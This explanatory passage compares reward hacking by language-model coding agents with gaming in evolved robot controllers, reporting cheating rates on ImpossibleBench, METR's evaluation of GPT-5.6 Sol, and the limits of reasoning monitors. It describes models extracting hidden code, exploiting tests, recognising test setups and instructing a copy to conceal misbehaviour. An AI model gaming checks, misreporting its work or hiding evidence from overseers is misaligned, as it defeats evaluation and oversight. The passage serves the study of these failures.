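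The amount of cheating depended heavily on the set-up. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost zero, but also lowered scores on the original benchmark. They also tried letting agents ask for human help and end the task, instead of making them keep submitting solutions after a failure. This reduced cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, another OpenAI model. Claude Opus 4.1's cheating rate changed much less.

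An experimenter could switch off the lamp in the two-door corridor, so that an evolved controller could not solve the task as intended. A controller that still scored well above 50% would have to be getting the answer from somewhere else, such as the order of the trials. This test would not detect positional memory, though, because a robot has to see the light before it can store the light's side in its position.

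### Three time horizons for one model

Cheating can make a measurement nearly meaningless, as it did when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. METR detected cheating more often than with any public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it submitted unfinished work containing code that revealed the hidden tests.

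| How METR treated runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. Counting a cheating run as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting it as a failure assumes the model couldn't have done the work without cheating, and Jain's results for Opus 4.8 suggest that this assumption is often wrong. Leaving the runs out removes the most informative evidence, because several long tasks then have no data.

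If METR could close the loopholes and rerun the same tasks, the new score would better measure what the model can do without cheating. It would still be imperfect if the model found other loopholes, as models did in training after their developers had cleaned the repositories.

METR instead concluded from other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI, that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR states that the review didn't change its conclusions.

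### Whether the agent can tell what the designer wanted

Evolution responds only to scores and has no representation of the designer's intention, whereas a language model receives its task in words and can often describe what the user wants. This difference matters in practice only if the description affects what the model does.

*ImpossibleBench* provides good evidence that the wording of instructions can change how often a language model cheats. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time when told to follow the specification, pass all the tests and leave them unmodified. When told to stop and explain if the tests were flawed, it cheated 1% of the time on the same tasks. An evolved controller has no input for such instructions, so its designer would have to change the score or the environment and evolve it again.

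Yet strict wording didn't always prevent cheating, even though the designers had said explicitly what they wanted. With such wording, o3 still cheated on 33% of the same tasks, and GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks.

The models sometimes mention the test itself in their written reasoning. In one of Gui's runs, the DeepSeek model wrote, "It's a benchmark setup, often they clone the repo at base commit", and then searched for the missing fix. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) studies such reasoning sentence by sentence, using programming tasks whose tests no correct program can pass. Its labels distinguish sentences in which the model commits to a hack from those in which it objects to the hack or only points out that the tests contradict each other.

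A model can also recognise a test it has never encountered before. In one of Jain's examples, an agent tried to reproduce an old bug in the program jq and failed because the installed version already included the fix. It inferred that someone had already solved the problem and looked for the solution. Digital organisms also evolved to respond differently in a test, but they did so through selection over many generations in the same test.

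Behaviour that looks like concealment is harder to interpret. Floreano and colleagues' robots evolved to keep their lights off near food without any idea of what other robots would learn from them. OpenAI told METR of incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Such an instruction is better evidence that the model represented what its overseers would object to, because the words describe the purpose.

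The contrast with evolution holds for the finished model but not for the reinforcement learning that shaped it. Training that rewards passing tests strengthens whatever behavior led to a pass, whether the model repaired the bug or copied the fix. A language model can therefore acquire a habit of looking for answers to copy, much as an evolved controller acquires a habit of following walls, and may act on it even when it could say that the user wants something else.

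A language model's written reasoning gives researchers evidence that they can't get from evolved controllers, but they can't rely on it alone. Zhong and colleagues had language models look for cheating in records of the agents' work. These monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42–65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. METR also warns that training a model against its written reasoning could put pressure on it to hide its intentions. METR might become more concerned if future models show much less open misbehaviour, because those models may have learned to evade detection.
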